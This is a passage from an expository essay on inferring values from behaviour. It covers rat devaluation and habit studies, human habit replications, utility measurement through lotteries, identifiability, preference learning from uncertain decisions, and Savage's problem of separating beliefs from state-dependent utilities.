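To test this, they taught 16 thirsty rats a two-step sequence. Some had to press the lever and then pull the chain, and the others had to do the reverse. When sucrose was the reward, the rats performed the first action 5 to 6 times a minute and the second 6 to 7 times. Eight rats were made ill with lithium chloride straight after this session, and the other eight six hours later, too late to put them off sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats that had been made ill straight away performed the second action less often than the others, but the first about as often.

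In a second experiment, every rat became ill right after drinking sucrose. Half then drank sucrose again and half drank water. In the test, the rats that had drunk sucrose again did less of the first action than the rats that had drunk water, but both groups did about the same amount of the second action.

This pattern is inconsistent with Bellman's equation. If the sucrose is worthless, so is the second action, and so is the first, because it leads only to the second. Yet the rats kept performing the first action after they had become less willing to perform the second. Balleine and colleagues think the two actions depend on different processes. Being close to the food affects the second action directly, much as the tone drew Holland's rats to the tray. The first depends on the rat's stored value for sucrose, which changes only when the rat tastes sucrose.

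Anyone inferring a rat's values therefore has to be careful, because a rat that keeps pressing for food it would now dislike may be sensibly pursuing the food based on an outdated estimate of how good it is. According to Blaisdell, some early experiments found no effect of devaluation because the rats had no chance to taste the food again.

### How value gets from the food to the lever

An animal that presses a lever to get a food pellet needs some way to work out the value of pressing from the value of the pellet that follows. In *Goal-directed decision making in prefrontal cortex*, Botvinick and An describe a method that a brain might use. Their computer model assumes a good outcome, calculates which action would most likely have led to it, and raises the probability of choosing that action. It then repeats the calculation with the new probabilities.

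In their simplest example, the left lever gives food worth 2 and the right lever gives food worth 1. The model converts these values into chances of a good result, which are 1 for the left lever and 0.75 for the right. It starts with a 0.5 probability of choosing each. Given a good result, the probability that it came from the left lever is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.57

The next round starts from 0.57 and gives 0.64, and after ten rounds the probability is about 0.95. If the food from the left lever becomes worthless, the chance of a good result from pressing that lever falls to 0.5. When the model starts again from even odds, its probability of choosing left is 0.4 after one round and under 0.02 after ten. It also switches to the right lever if the left one stops delivering its food, so it passes both tests that experimenters give to rats. Botvinick and An prove that the method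 also finds the best plan for problems with several steps. The choices at the last steps settle first, then the earlier ones, as in backward induction.

A model can show that a method works without showing that brains use it. Experiments on people give more direct evidence. In *Preference by Association* (2012), Wimmer and Shohamy first showed people pairs of pictures, with one picture following the other. Later, the second picture in some pairs came with money. People then chose between the first pictures, none of which had come with money, and tended to prefer those whose partners had. The preference varied in strength between people and was related to activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, while they were learning which pictures came with money.

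The first pictures didn't cause anyone to receive money, so under the causal rule from the smoking example they should have gained no value. Value spread to them anyway through memory, much as feelings spread in Hume's account. Such a mechanism would usually give value to useful actions, because causes tend to come just before their effects, but it would also give value to things that merely happened to come first.

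Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Experience replay is associated with efficient nonlocal learning*, studied how a reward can affect the value of actions a person hasn't just taken. People learned several routes to the same few destinations, so a reward at the end of one route also showed that another was worth taking. After a reward, magnetic recordings of their brains showed signs of the other route being replayed backwards from its end, at about 160 milliseconds a step. People with more of this backward replay learned more efficiently, and there was more of it for routes that would be useful later. These are correlations, so the replay may accompany the learning without producing it. Still, the replay follows the same order as the shopper's calculation on paper, which also starts at the reward and steps backwards.

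### Pressing for food they won't eat

In 1982, Adams found that after enough training, devaluing a food no longer reduces how much rats press for it. Nelson (2006) describes the experiments in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards and others 500, one for each press, and then made the food unpleasant for half of each group by making them ill. When the rats were tested without food, the illness reduced pressing in those that had earned 100 rewards but not in those that had earned 500.

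Longer training hadn't stopped the food from becoming unpleasant. When Adams let the lever deliver food again, the rats that had been ill pressed less, however much training they'd had. So the highly trained rats had been working for food they didn't want when they got it. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour a habit. The lever triggers the pressing, and the current value of the food no longer affects it.

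Another of Adams's experiments suggests that repeating an action is only part of what makes it a habit. He gave one group of rats many free rewards in the box with the levers withdrawn, so that they got as much food as highly trained rats but pressed the levers less.

| Group | Rewards earned by pressing | Total rewards received | Pressed less after illness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 100 | 100 | Yes |
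| Long training | 500 | 500 | No |
| Short training plus free food | 100 | About 500 | No |

The third group had no more practice at earning food than the first, but behaved like the second. Long experience with the food seems to matter, as well as long practice with the lever.

The reward schedule also makes a difference. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) rewarded some rats after a certain average number of presses, so faster pressing brought more food. For others, a reward became available only after some time had passed, so pressing faster gained them little. Only the first group remained sensitive to devaluation. Rats in the second group had often pressed more without getting more, and may have lost track of the connection between pressing and food. In Nelson's experiments, rats developed habits as their pressing settled to a steady rate. Changing the schedule or the size of the reward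 made highly trained rats sensitive to the food's value again.

Habits can also survive a broken link between an action and its outcome. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats to press two levers for pellets, earning either 120 or 360 on each. The researchers then gave the rats free sugar solution, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats with less training held back on that lever, but rats with more training kept pressing it.

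Not every study finds that long training produces habits. Colwill and Rescorla gave rats a lot of practice at one action and less at another, and devaluation reduced both equally. Their rats learned several actions for different foods, while Adams's rats had one lever and one food. Dickinson and colleagues suggest that having several things to do keeps a rat aware of how its food depends on its actions, because the pellets stop each time it leaves the lever for something else. A rat that presses at a steady rate all day never sees the pellets stop.

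An animal acting from habit can still choose the right action for each signal. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. When tested without food, they still chose the right lever, and rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as rats without one. When the food returned, the rats with the aversion pressed less. These rats had known how to get the food but had not wanted it, although the first test alone could have suggested that they did.

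The rat may still have the knowledge it isn't using. Coutureau and Killcross (2003) temporarily shut down the infralimbic cortex, a small area near the front of the brain, in highly trained rats. The rats began to take account of the food's value again. Nelson concludes that they still knew what the lever was for, and that the habit had been suppressing this knowledge. A habit is therefore weak evidence of what an animal believes or wants now, and better evidence of what used to be worth doing.

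### Habits in people

Nelson quotes a man who set out to fetch his car but stopped on the back porch to put on his boots and gardening jacket. Most people have done something similar. But psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to create a habit in the laboratory and show that training caused it.

People respond to devaluation after a little training. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions, each of which earned a different food, then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. In a test without food, they chose the action that had earned that food less often.

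Tricomi and colleagues (2009) added longer training. Of their 31 participants, 16 spent one day pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, and 15 spent three days. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the three-day group kept pressing, which looked just like Adams's result.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show such an effect and failed each time. Two of the attempts used the same task as Tricomi and colleagues. The original effect was so large that 16 people should usually have been enough to detect it, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group.

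Another of their experiments used mild electric shocks. A square on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could prevent by pressing a left pedal, and the right side worked the same way. Some of the 74 students had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. A student with a strong habit would keep pressing the pedal for that wrist when the warning appeared, but the students with more practice were no more likely to do this than those with less.

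Two other teams also repeated the snack experiment, one of them at several sites, and found no effect of extra training. But in both studies, most people in each group kept pressing almost as much for the food they had just filled up on. The teams suggested that the task creates habits within a day, so two more days of training make no difference.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat the snacks as they earned them, so a person who was full could sensibly keep collecting food for later, or press out of boredom. To rule this out, the researchers used money instead. After one or three days of training, they changed one of the two outcomes from a gain to a loss, which nobody would want to save up.

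Most of their 107 participants stopped responding for the outcome that now lost them money, however long they had trained. People who had misunderstood the change were more likely to keep responding. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the two snack studies and found that people whose snack had lost less of its appeal also appeared more habitual.

This makes it doubtful that one day of pressing keys creates a strong habit. People may still have habits but override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention experiments in which people gave the old, habitual response when they had to answer very quickly, but the correct one when they had more time. None of the snack or money tasks required such quick answers. The man in the porch wasn't hurrying, but he wasn't paying attention.

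### When a means becomes an end

A rat with a habit presses without wanting the food. People can also come to want for its own sake something they first wanted only for what it led to. John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* was money, which people at first value only for what it will buy, though some come to care more about having it than about spending it. In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport named this the functional autonomy of motives. He described a man who went to sea to earn a living, grew to love the sea, and still longed for it after becoming a wealthy banker.

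Cadilhac and colleagues give the example of a smoker whose friends nag her about it. She likes smoking, but she cares more about a healthy life without nagging, so she quits. At first she still craves cigarettes, and would smoke if it didn't harm her health or lead to nagging. Months later she finds that she dislikes smoking. She has learned nothing new about cigarettes or her friends, so Cadilhac and colleagues say that her intrinsic preferences have changed without any change in her beliefs. Similarly, some people who give up meat for their health miss bacon at first and later lose the taste for it.

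If her friends had promised never to mention smoking again, and she could somehow have smoked without harming her health, she would have started again in the first month but not in the sixth. This applies the experimenters' method to a person by removing the reason for a preference and seeing whether the preference remains. People can also test themselves this way by imagining that the reason is gone.

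But they may get the wrong answer. Rats often had to taste a food again before they knew what it was worth to them, and people may be no better at predicting how they would feel. The banker can imagine a life at sea and feel sure that he wants it for itself. After a week on a ship, he might find that he actually misses being 25.

Continuing to do something is also poor evidence of wanting to do it. Someone who still saves every spare penny long after becoming rich may enjoy having the money, as Mill's example suggests. But they may be saving out of habit and get nothing from it, or they may have decided years ago that saving is worthwhile and never reconsidered. Reminding them that they are no longer poor could change their mind in the last case. It would make little difference to someone who enjoys having the money, because they already know they are rich.

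The hardest preferences to classify are those whose reasons the person has forgotten. If the shopper forgets about the chocolate but keeps the stored value of being at the supermarket, being there will just seem nice. The preference will seem intrinsic because no belief about the consequences of being there comes to mind, though it began as an instrumental preference and might disappear if the shopper remembered the reason for it. Similarly, a man may still dislike and avoid a restaurant after forgetting that it once made him ill. If the restaurant changes its kitchen and the food becomes safe, he has no reason to think the change is relevant to him.

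## Sure things and lotteries: reading values back from choices with known odds

It is hard to infer a rat's values from its lever presses, because an observer can't be sure what the rat expects to happen or whether it is acting from habit. The inference is much easier when the observer knows the odds and knows that the chooser maximises expected utility. Then only the utilities are unknown, and the observer can measure them by offering lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this idea to Frank Ramsey, who suggested it in 1926, and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who later built a theory of utility on it.

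### Closing in on a utility

A traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, with Bangkok somewhere in between. Because the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, the observer can set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The traveller then chooses between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives a trip to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise a trip to Amsterdam:

EU(lottery) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

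If the traveller takes Bangkok, its utility is at least p, and more than p unless the traveller was indifferent. If the traveller takes the lottery, Bangkok's utility is at most p. A single choice gives only one of these bounds, so someone who prefers Bangkok to an even chance of Cardiff might value Bangkok at 0.51 or at 0.99.

The observer can narrow this down by setting each new p halfway between the limits found so far. A traveller who values Bangkok at 0.6 would choose like this:

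| Chance of Cardiff in the lottery | Traveller takes | Bangkok's utility is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Bangkok | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Lottery | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Lottery | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | Bangkok | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

Each choice halves the interval, so after ten choices it is less than 0.001 wide.

Choices between the cities themselves would show only that the traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, which fits any utility for Bangkok between 0 and 1. The ranking would not be enough to predict which lotteries the traveller would accept, just as the two brothers who ranked their sister's outcomes alike could still choose different treatments.

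The table would give an interval even for someone who answered the questions by tossing a coin. To test whether the traveller maximises expected utility, the observer has to ask more questions than it takes to measure the utilities. If Bangkok is worth 0.6, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is worth 0.3. The traveller should swap it for a lottery with a 0.35 chance of Cardiff, but not for one with a 0.25 chance. If the traveller does the opposite, the measured utilities don't explain the choices.

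People may also turn down a lottery because they have to prepare before they learn the outcome. A traveller who has to buy clothes before learning the destination is in the same position as the host who had to buy the wine. The traveller's refusal may look like a dislike of risk when the problem is not knowing what to pack.

### Outcomes that always come together

The observer could set the odds in the traveller's lotteries. Usually an observer is limited to the actions available to the agent, and these may not be varied enough to reveal every utility.

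To see when they are, suppose the observer somehow knows the exact expected utility of every action, on a scale with a fixed zero and unit. This is more than choices normally reveal. The observer also knows the odds, and writes them in a table P with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. The expected utility formula for all the actions together is then

v = Pu

where u is the list of the outcomes' utilities and v is the list of the actions' expected utilities. Two different lists u and u′ fit the same v whenever P(u − u′) = 0. So u is identified only if no difference between two lists, other than zero, disappears when multiplied by P. Mathematicians call this full column rank. It means that no column of P is a weighted sum of the others, and it requires at least as many actions as outcomes.

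A retired man can stay at home, which is worth 0 to him, or go to one of two cafés. Each café is sometimes closed, but when it is open he gets coffee and company.

| Action | Chance of coffee | Chance of company | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near café | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Far café | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

If the utilities of coffee and company add up, we can infer only that they total 10. Coffee might be worth 6 and company 4, or coffee 10 and company nothing, or even coffee 15 and company −5, in which case he goes to the café in spite of the people there. Watching him for another ten years would not separate the two values, because the columns for coffee and company are identical.

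Now a kiosk opens that always has takeaway coffee but nowhere to sit, so its row in the table is 1 and 0. If going there is worth 6 to him, coffee is worth 6 and company is worth 4.

The new action has to separate the outcomes clearly. Suppose that instead of the kiosk there were a third café with a 0.9 chance of coffee and a 0.85 chance of company. It would be worth 8.8 to him, only 0.2 less than the near café. In principle this identifies both utilities, since 0.2 divided by the 0.05 difference in the chance of company is 4. But if the observer estimated the third café's value just 0.1 too low, at 8.7, company would seem to be worth 6.

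The calculation also assumes that coffee and company have separate values that add up. Outcomes in the expected utility formula must exclude one another, so "coffee with company" is a single outcome, and coffee alone is another. If coffee tastes better in company, the 4 includes that improvement. The observer could check how much he values visiting a friend who serves nothing. If this is worth only 3, the remaining 1 comes from having both at once.

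The same problem can arise with votes. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, imagine an election in which the candidates aged 50 or over are also the ones with at least 25 years of political experience. Someone who votes for one of them may value age or experience, and we couldn't tell which from any number of votes between these candidates. To find out, we would need a candidate with only one of the two traits, such as a 55-year-old newcomer.

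### Why difficult decisions are more informative

An observer who can't choose the questions has to wait for ones that reveal people's preferences. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how long this takes when people repeatedly make the same kind of yes-or-no decision.

Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The patient's records and test results imply some probability q that the patient is having one. Treating someone who isn't having a heart attack costs c, and failing to treat someone who is costs 1 − c. The right decision costs nothing. The expected costs are:

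Treating = (1 − q) × c

Not treating = q × (1 − c)

Treating is at least as good as not treating whenever q is at least c, so c is both a measure of the doctor's values and the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. One number is enough because the decision depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, c is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the doctor treats anyone with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack.

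An observer who sees the doctor treat a patient at 12% and send another home at 7% knows that c is between 0.07 and 0.12. Patients at 1% or 95% reveal almost nothing, because nearly any doctor would make the same decision about them. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after seeing m decisions, if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

Here p_c measures how common close cases are. On each side of the threshold, the chance that a patient's q is within ε of it must be at least p_c × ε. The observer needs to see at least one such patient on each side. The chance of seeing none on a given side in m decisions is at most e^(−p_c × ε × m), and the formula ensures that twice this chance is at most δ.

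To find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the observer needs 74 decisions if p_c is 1, as it would be if every value of q were equally common. If close cases are ten times rarer, the observer needs 738. No other method would do much better, because Laidlaw and Russell also prove that the number of decisions required in the worst case grows in the same proportion.

If every case is clear, q is always 0 or 1, and a doctor with any c between 0 and 1 makes the same decisions, so an observer can't narrow down c however many decisions they see. For this reason Laidlaw and Russell argue that uncertainty makes it easier to learn what people value, although one might expect the opposite. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test. But people may disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, depending on how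 they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

An observer who could choose the cases would do far better. They could find c to within 0.05 in four questions by halving the interval each time. But people may decide differently about a case described in a question than about one they face at work.

These results depend on the observer knowing the probabilities and the doctor using the same ones. A doctor who treats patients with a 5% chance of a heart attack may dread missing one, or may overestimate the risk. The doctor may also ignore some of the data. If the observer knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the observer can work out q from those alone and needs no more decisions than before. If the observer must also discover what the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so doubling the precision takes four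 times as many. Even this rate requires a further technical condition.

The method can also show whether a doctor applies the same standard to all patients. The observer estimates c separately for patients with and without insurance. Suppose a doctor treats insured patients when their chance of a heart attack is at least 10%, but uninsured patients only when it is at least 20%. This doctor counts a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment for insured patients, but only four times as bad for uninsured patients.

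### How people do it

People often infer each other's preferences without knowing this mathematics. If Alice orders the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich, her friends may conclude that she loves eggplant. If that box is also the only one with a cookie, they may suspect that she wanted the cookie. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) propose in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* that people do this by imagining what someone with various preferences would choose, then reasoning backwards from the actual choice.

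Their version of the proposal has two parts. The first is a decision rule called the logit model, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(choose option j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k), summed over all the options k

U_j is the total utility of everything in option j. The second part is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a choice given someone's utilities into the probability of those utilities given the choice.

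Suppose someone picks a bag containing candy X over a bag containing candy A. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to them, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If X is worth 2, the chance that they pick it is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.64. If X is worth 1, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.41. After seeing the choice, the probability that X is worth 2 is therefore

0.4 × 0.64 / (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.41) = 0.51

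The same calculation for other choices gives:

| Choice | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| Before any choice | 0.40 |
| A bag with X and A over a bag with X and B | 0.40 |
| A bag with X and A over a bag with B | 0.45 |
| A bag with X over a bag with A | 0.51 |
| A bag with X over bags with A and with B | 0.56 |

If every bag contains X, we can't tell from someone's choice of bag how much they value X, just as we can't tell how much they value coffee or company from their visits to a café that always provides both.

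These choices are all between sure things, but they can reveal more than a ranking because the logit model makes choices partly random. Someone who values X at 1 more than A picks X 73% of the time, and someone who values it at 3 more picks it 95% of the time. A perfect maximiser would pick X every time in both cases. An observer can therefore infer how strongly people prefer an option from how often they choose it, but only if the observer knows how random their choices are.

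Jern and colleagues tested the model on 85 students, who each sorted 47 cards. Each card showed that someone had picked an option containing X from a set of one to five. For 43 of the students, the options were bags of candy, and these students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For the other 42, the options were sets of electric shocks, and they sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate shock X.

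The model's order closely matched the students' average order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks (1 would be a perfect match). Both halves of Bayes' rule were necessary for this match. An order based only on how likely each choice would be if the person liked X best had a correlation of −0.51 for candy, and one based only on how surprising each choice was had a correlation of 0.74.

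The rival explanation is that people use surface features, such as how many items the person gave up. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features, fitted their weights on some of the cards and predicted the rest. The correlations were 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks. A fitting method less likely to fit noise raised these to 0.85 and 0.88, so for shocks the features did almost as well as the model. But the model didn't need fitted weights or a hand-made list of features.

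The students also agreed less with each other about shocks. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) divided 29 of the 39 students they analysed into four groups. Eight students seemed to judge how tolerable X was in itself. On that view, accepting shocks A and X together instead of a single shock B is strong evidence that X isn't too bad. Twelve seemed to judge whether X was the most tolerable shock of all, and the same choice is only weak evidence of that. Simple features better described the judgments of the other nine.

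A second experiment used a case that had puzzled the psychologist Darren Newtson in 1974. One person picks X over C and over E. Another picks X and A together over two other pairs. The second person gives up more, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but also gets A, which suggests a weaker one. The model rates the first person's liking for X as slightly stronger, and so did the participants.

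In a third experiment, 30 people compared choices that would be equally informative if everyone always picked the best option. For example, they judged that someone who had picked X repeatedly liked it more than someone who had picked it once did. A perfect maximiser would pick the same thing every time, so repeating the choice would reveal nothing new. The participants evidently expected people to be less consistent.

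The choosers in these experiments were imaginary and had no actual preferences, so the results show how people infer preferences but not how often their inferences are right.

Children seem to reason in a similar way. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that a model of the same kind matched children's inferences in several experiments. One clue children use is a selection that doesn't look random. If a fifth of the toys in a box are red and someone takes out five red ones, the chance of picking them blindly is about 1 in 3,000, but if all the toys are red, taking five red ones is no evidence of liking red.

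### What belongs in the description of an outcome

The logit model makes a mistake when an observer lists equivalent options separately. A commuter who likes driving and taking the bus equally would drive half the time. If the bus company paints some of its buses blue and the observer lists "red bus" and "blue bus" as separate options, the model predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. An observer using the model would then take a decision to drive as stronger evidence of liking cars, even though the commuter's preferences haven't changed. Jern and colleagues point out that other decision rules can allow for similar options, but the observer still has to know that the colour doesn't matter to the commuter.

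One can also draw too few distinctions between outcomes. In a version of an example the economist Peter Diamond gave in 1967, two patients, Ann and Ben, have an equal claim to a kidney that only one of them can have. A hospital planner is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a fair coin than do either. As with the host's two dinners, no utilities for the two outcomes fit these preferences, because an even chance of two equally good outcomes is worth as much as either.

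The natural response is that the planner cares about fairness, so "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "Ann gets the kidney because the planner picked her" are different outcomes. If the first is worth 1.2 and the second 1, and the same holds for Ben, then the coin toss is worth 1.2 and the planner's preference for it fits expected utility.

But if an observer may add anything to the description of an outcome, they can explain any choice by including the action itself. Suppose someone hates getting wet and believes it will pour, but walks into the rain without an umbrella. The observer can say this person assigns a utility of 1 to "getting wet, having left the umbrella at home" and 0 to everything else. The same method works for every other action, so the theory no longer rules out any choice.

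The observer also can't recover the utilities if the action counts as part of the outcome. With two actions and two outcomes, wet and dry, the table P has two rows and two columns, and the observer can find both utilities if the umbrella changes the odds. Including the action in the outcome makes four outcomes but still only two actions, so P can't have full column rank. Lotteries fail too, because the halving method assumes that Bangkok is the same outcome in every question. If "Bangkok, having turned down an even chance of Cardiff" differs from "Bangkok, having turned down a 0.75 chance of Cardiff", each answer is about a different outcome, and the observer can't combine the intervals.

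The philosopher John Broome argues that this is a serious problem for followers of Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes moderate Humeans as people who think that no single preference is irrational, but that some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Broome imagines a man called Maurice who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. On his view, staying at home is therefore two different outcomes, depending on what he turned down, and his preferences don't go in a circle.

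If Maurice can always do this, a ban on circular preferences rules nothing out. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness is a good reason to care how Ann got the kidney, so the planner may distinguish the outcomes. A difference in the colour of a bus would usually not justify distinguishing two outcomes. But this restriction implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies.

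A moderate Humean can reply that decision theory starts from outcomes as the agent sees them and leaves open whether the agent is right to see them that way. The philosopher James Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he minds that mountaineering was the alternative. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences went in a circle, or doesn't care, they are irrational. Either reply may be enough for Maurice, who knows what he cares about. Both are less useful to an observer who sees only his choices and must decide which distinctions to allow before inferring anything from them.

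Distinguishing too few outcomes can make a sensible person look inconsistent. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. If tea is the same outcome both times, adding an option the visitor didn't want has reversed the choice between tea and going home. But the offer also revealed something about the friend, and the visitor may see tea with a cocaine user as a different outcome, worse than going home.

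Dietrich and List offer a more systematic way to limit the distinctions. On their account, people's preferences depend on which properties of the options they are paying attention to at the time, but their ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed. For instance, someone might rank cakes that are both sweet and healthy first, then those that are only healthy, then only sweet, then neither. When thinking about both properties, this person prefers a plain healthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one. At a party, they may think only about sweetness and choose the other way. An observer who saw both choices might conclude that the person had stopped valuing health, though the underlying ranking is the same.

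An observer who could invent a new property for every choice could explain any choice, so Dietrich and List require a hypothesis about which properties people attend to, when they attend to them, or how they rank them. They show that even a weak hypothesis can be tested. If nobody attends to more than three properties at once, those properties can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 kinds of cake, so a person who strictly ranked nine cakes in a single sitting would refute the hypothesis. Because their account deals with choices between sure things, it gives rankings of properties rather than utilities. Measuring utilities would still take something like a lottery.

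The planner shows how the two can work together. Suppose organising a draw delays the operation and creates a chance w that the kidney will spoil, an outcome worth 0. The draw is then worth (1 − w) × 1.2, which is more than 1 only if w is below 1/6. An observer who sees the planner stop holding draws when w reaches about 1/6 can infer that fairness adds about 0.2 to the value of the outcome. If the planner cares about fairness, they should accept a similar risk when two patients with equal claims need the same liver. The observer could explain the kidney choice equally well with a utility for "having tossed a coin over this kidney", but could not use that utility to predict the choice about the liver.

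## A bet on rain: telling what an agent wants from what it believes

The traveller's choices revealed the value of a trip to Bangkok because the observer and the traveller agreed on the odds of each lottery. But in most real choices, people act on their own estimates of the odds, and an observer who sees only the choices has to work out those estimates and the utilities together.

### Two people who accept the same bets

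Mia thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.5, and an extra pound is worth 1 to her in any weather. Omar thinks the chance is 0.8. He likes to spend his money at a beach café that closes when it rains, so an extra pound is worth 0.625 to him in rain and 2.5 on a dry day. Someone offers them both a bet that pays £x if it rains and £y if it stays dry, where a negative number is a loss.

Mia = 0.5 × 1 × x + 0.5 × 1 × y = 0.5x + 0.5y

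Omar = 0.8 × 0.625 × x + 0.2 × 2.5 × y = 0.5x + 0.5y

The bet has the same expected utility for both of them, whatever x and y are. If it pays £12 in rain and loses £10 on a dry day, its expected utility is 1 for each of them, so they both accept. Omar thinks rain is more likely than Mia does, but he cares less about winning.

Many other people would bet the same way:

| Chance of rain | Value of £1 in rain | Value of £1 on a dry day | Chance × value, rain | Chance × value, dry |
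|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bets depend only on the last two columns. For any probability above 0 and below 1, some values of money produce the same bets, because we can multiply a probability by some number and divide the value of money by the same number.

This doesn't matter to a bookmaker who only wants to know which bets Omar will take. But anyone who used his bets as a weather forecast would put the chance of rain at 0.5, when he thinks it is 0.8.

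### How Savage got a unique probability

The statistician Leonard Savage thought that bets could reveal beliefs. In his view, someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than if it stays dry must think rain is more likely. In 1954 he proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities, and with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

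This works only if £10 is worth the same to the agent in both cases. Omar is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if it stays dry, so Savage's method would give him a probability of 0.5 for rain. Comparing the bet on rain with a bet on drawing a red card gives the same wrong answer, because Omar values £10 on a red card at 0.5 × (0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 25) = 5 and £10 on rain at 0.8 × 6.25 = 5.

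*Context-dependent Utilities* explains that, under one of Savage's axioms, a preference between two fixed outcomes must not depend on which event has happened. Someone who prefers £10 to £5 in rain must also prefer it on a dry day. The axiom rules out, for example, a person who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses only when it is wet. But Omar satisfies it, because he prefers more money to less in any weather. The weather changes only how strongly he prefers one amount to another.

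So there are two separate assumptions, that a person's ranking of outcomes stays the same from state to state and that the gaps in value between those outcomes do too. We can test only the first by observing people's choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls the second a "convention" that the axioms don't imply. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we adopt this convention.

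Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the convention can depend on an arbitrary choice of currency. In a version of their example, a euro will be worth one dollar if a government wins an election and two dollars if it loses. A voter is indifferent between receiving $10 if the government wins and receiving $10 if it loses. An economist who assumes that a dollar has the same value to the voter either way infers that the voter gives each result a probability of 1/2.

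Another economist assumes that a euro has the same value either way. The voter values €10 if the government wins as much as €5 if it loses, because each is worth $10. This economist therefore infers a probability of 2/3 that the government will lose. Both economists can explain all the voter's bets, and both use a utility that stays the same whoever wins.

We can't avoid the problem by describing the outcomes more fully, as "£10 on a rainy day" and "£10 on a dry day", and still use Savage's proof. The proof requires that any outcome could follow in any state, and nobody can win "£10 on a rainy day" if the day is dry.

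The problem also arises with insurance and medical decisions. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adapts a case that Savage discussed in letters with the economist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. She would lose 10 (in thousands of dollars) if he recovers and gain 90 if he doesn't, so

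P(no recovery) / P(recovery) = (value of money if he recovers / value of money if he doesn't) / 9

If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 0.9 chance of recovering. But she would much rather have money that they could spend together. If it is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, she thinks the chance is 0.75, and if it is worth nine times as much, she thinks it is 0.5. Savage accepted that the problem was serious, but told Aumann, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

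### Ways to separate the two

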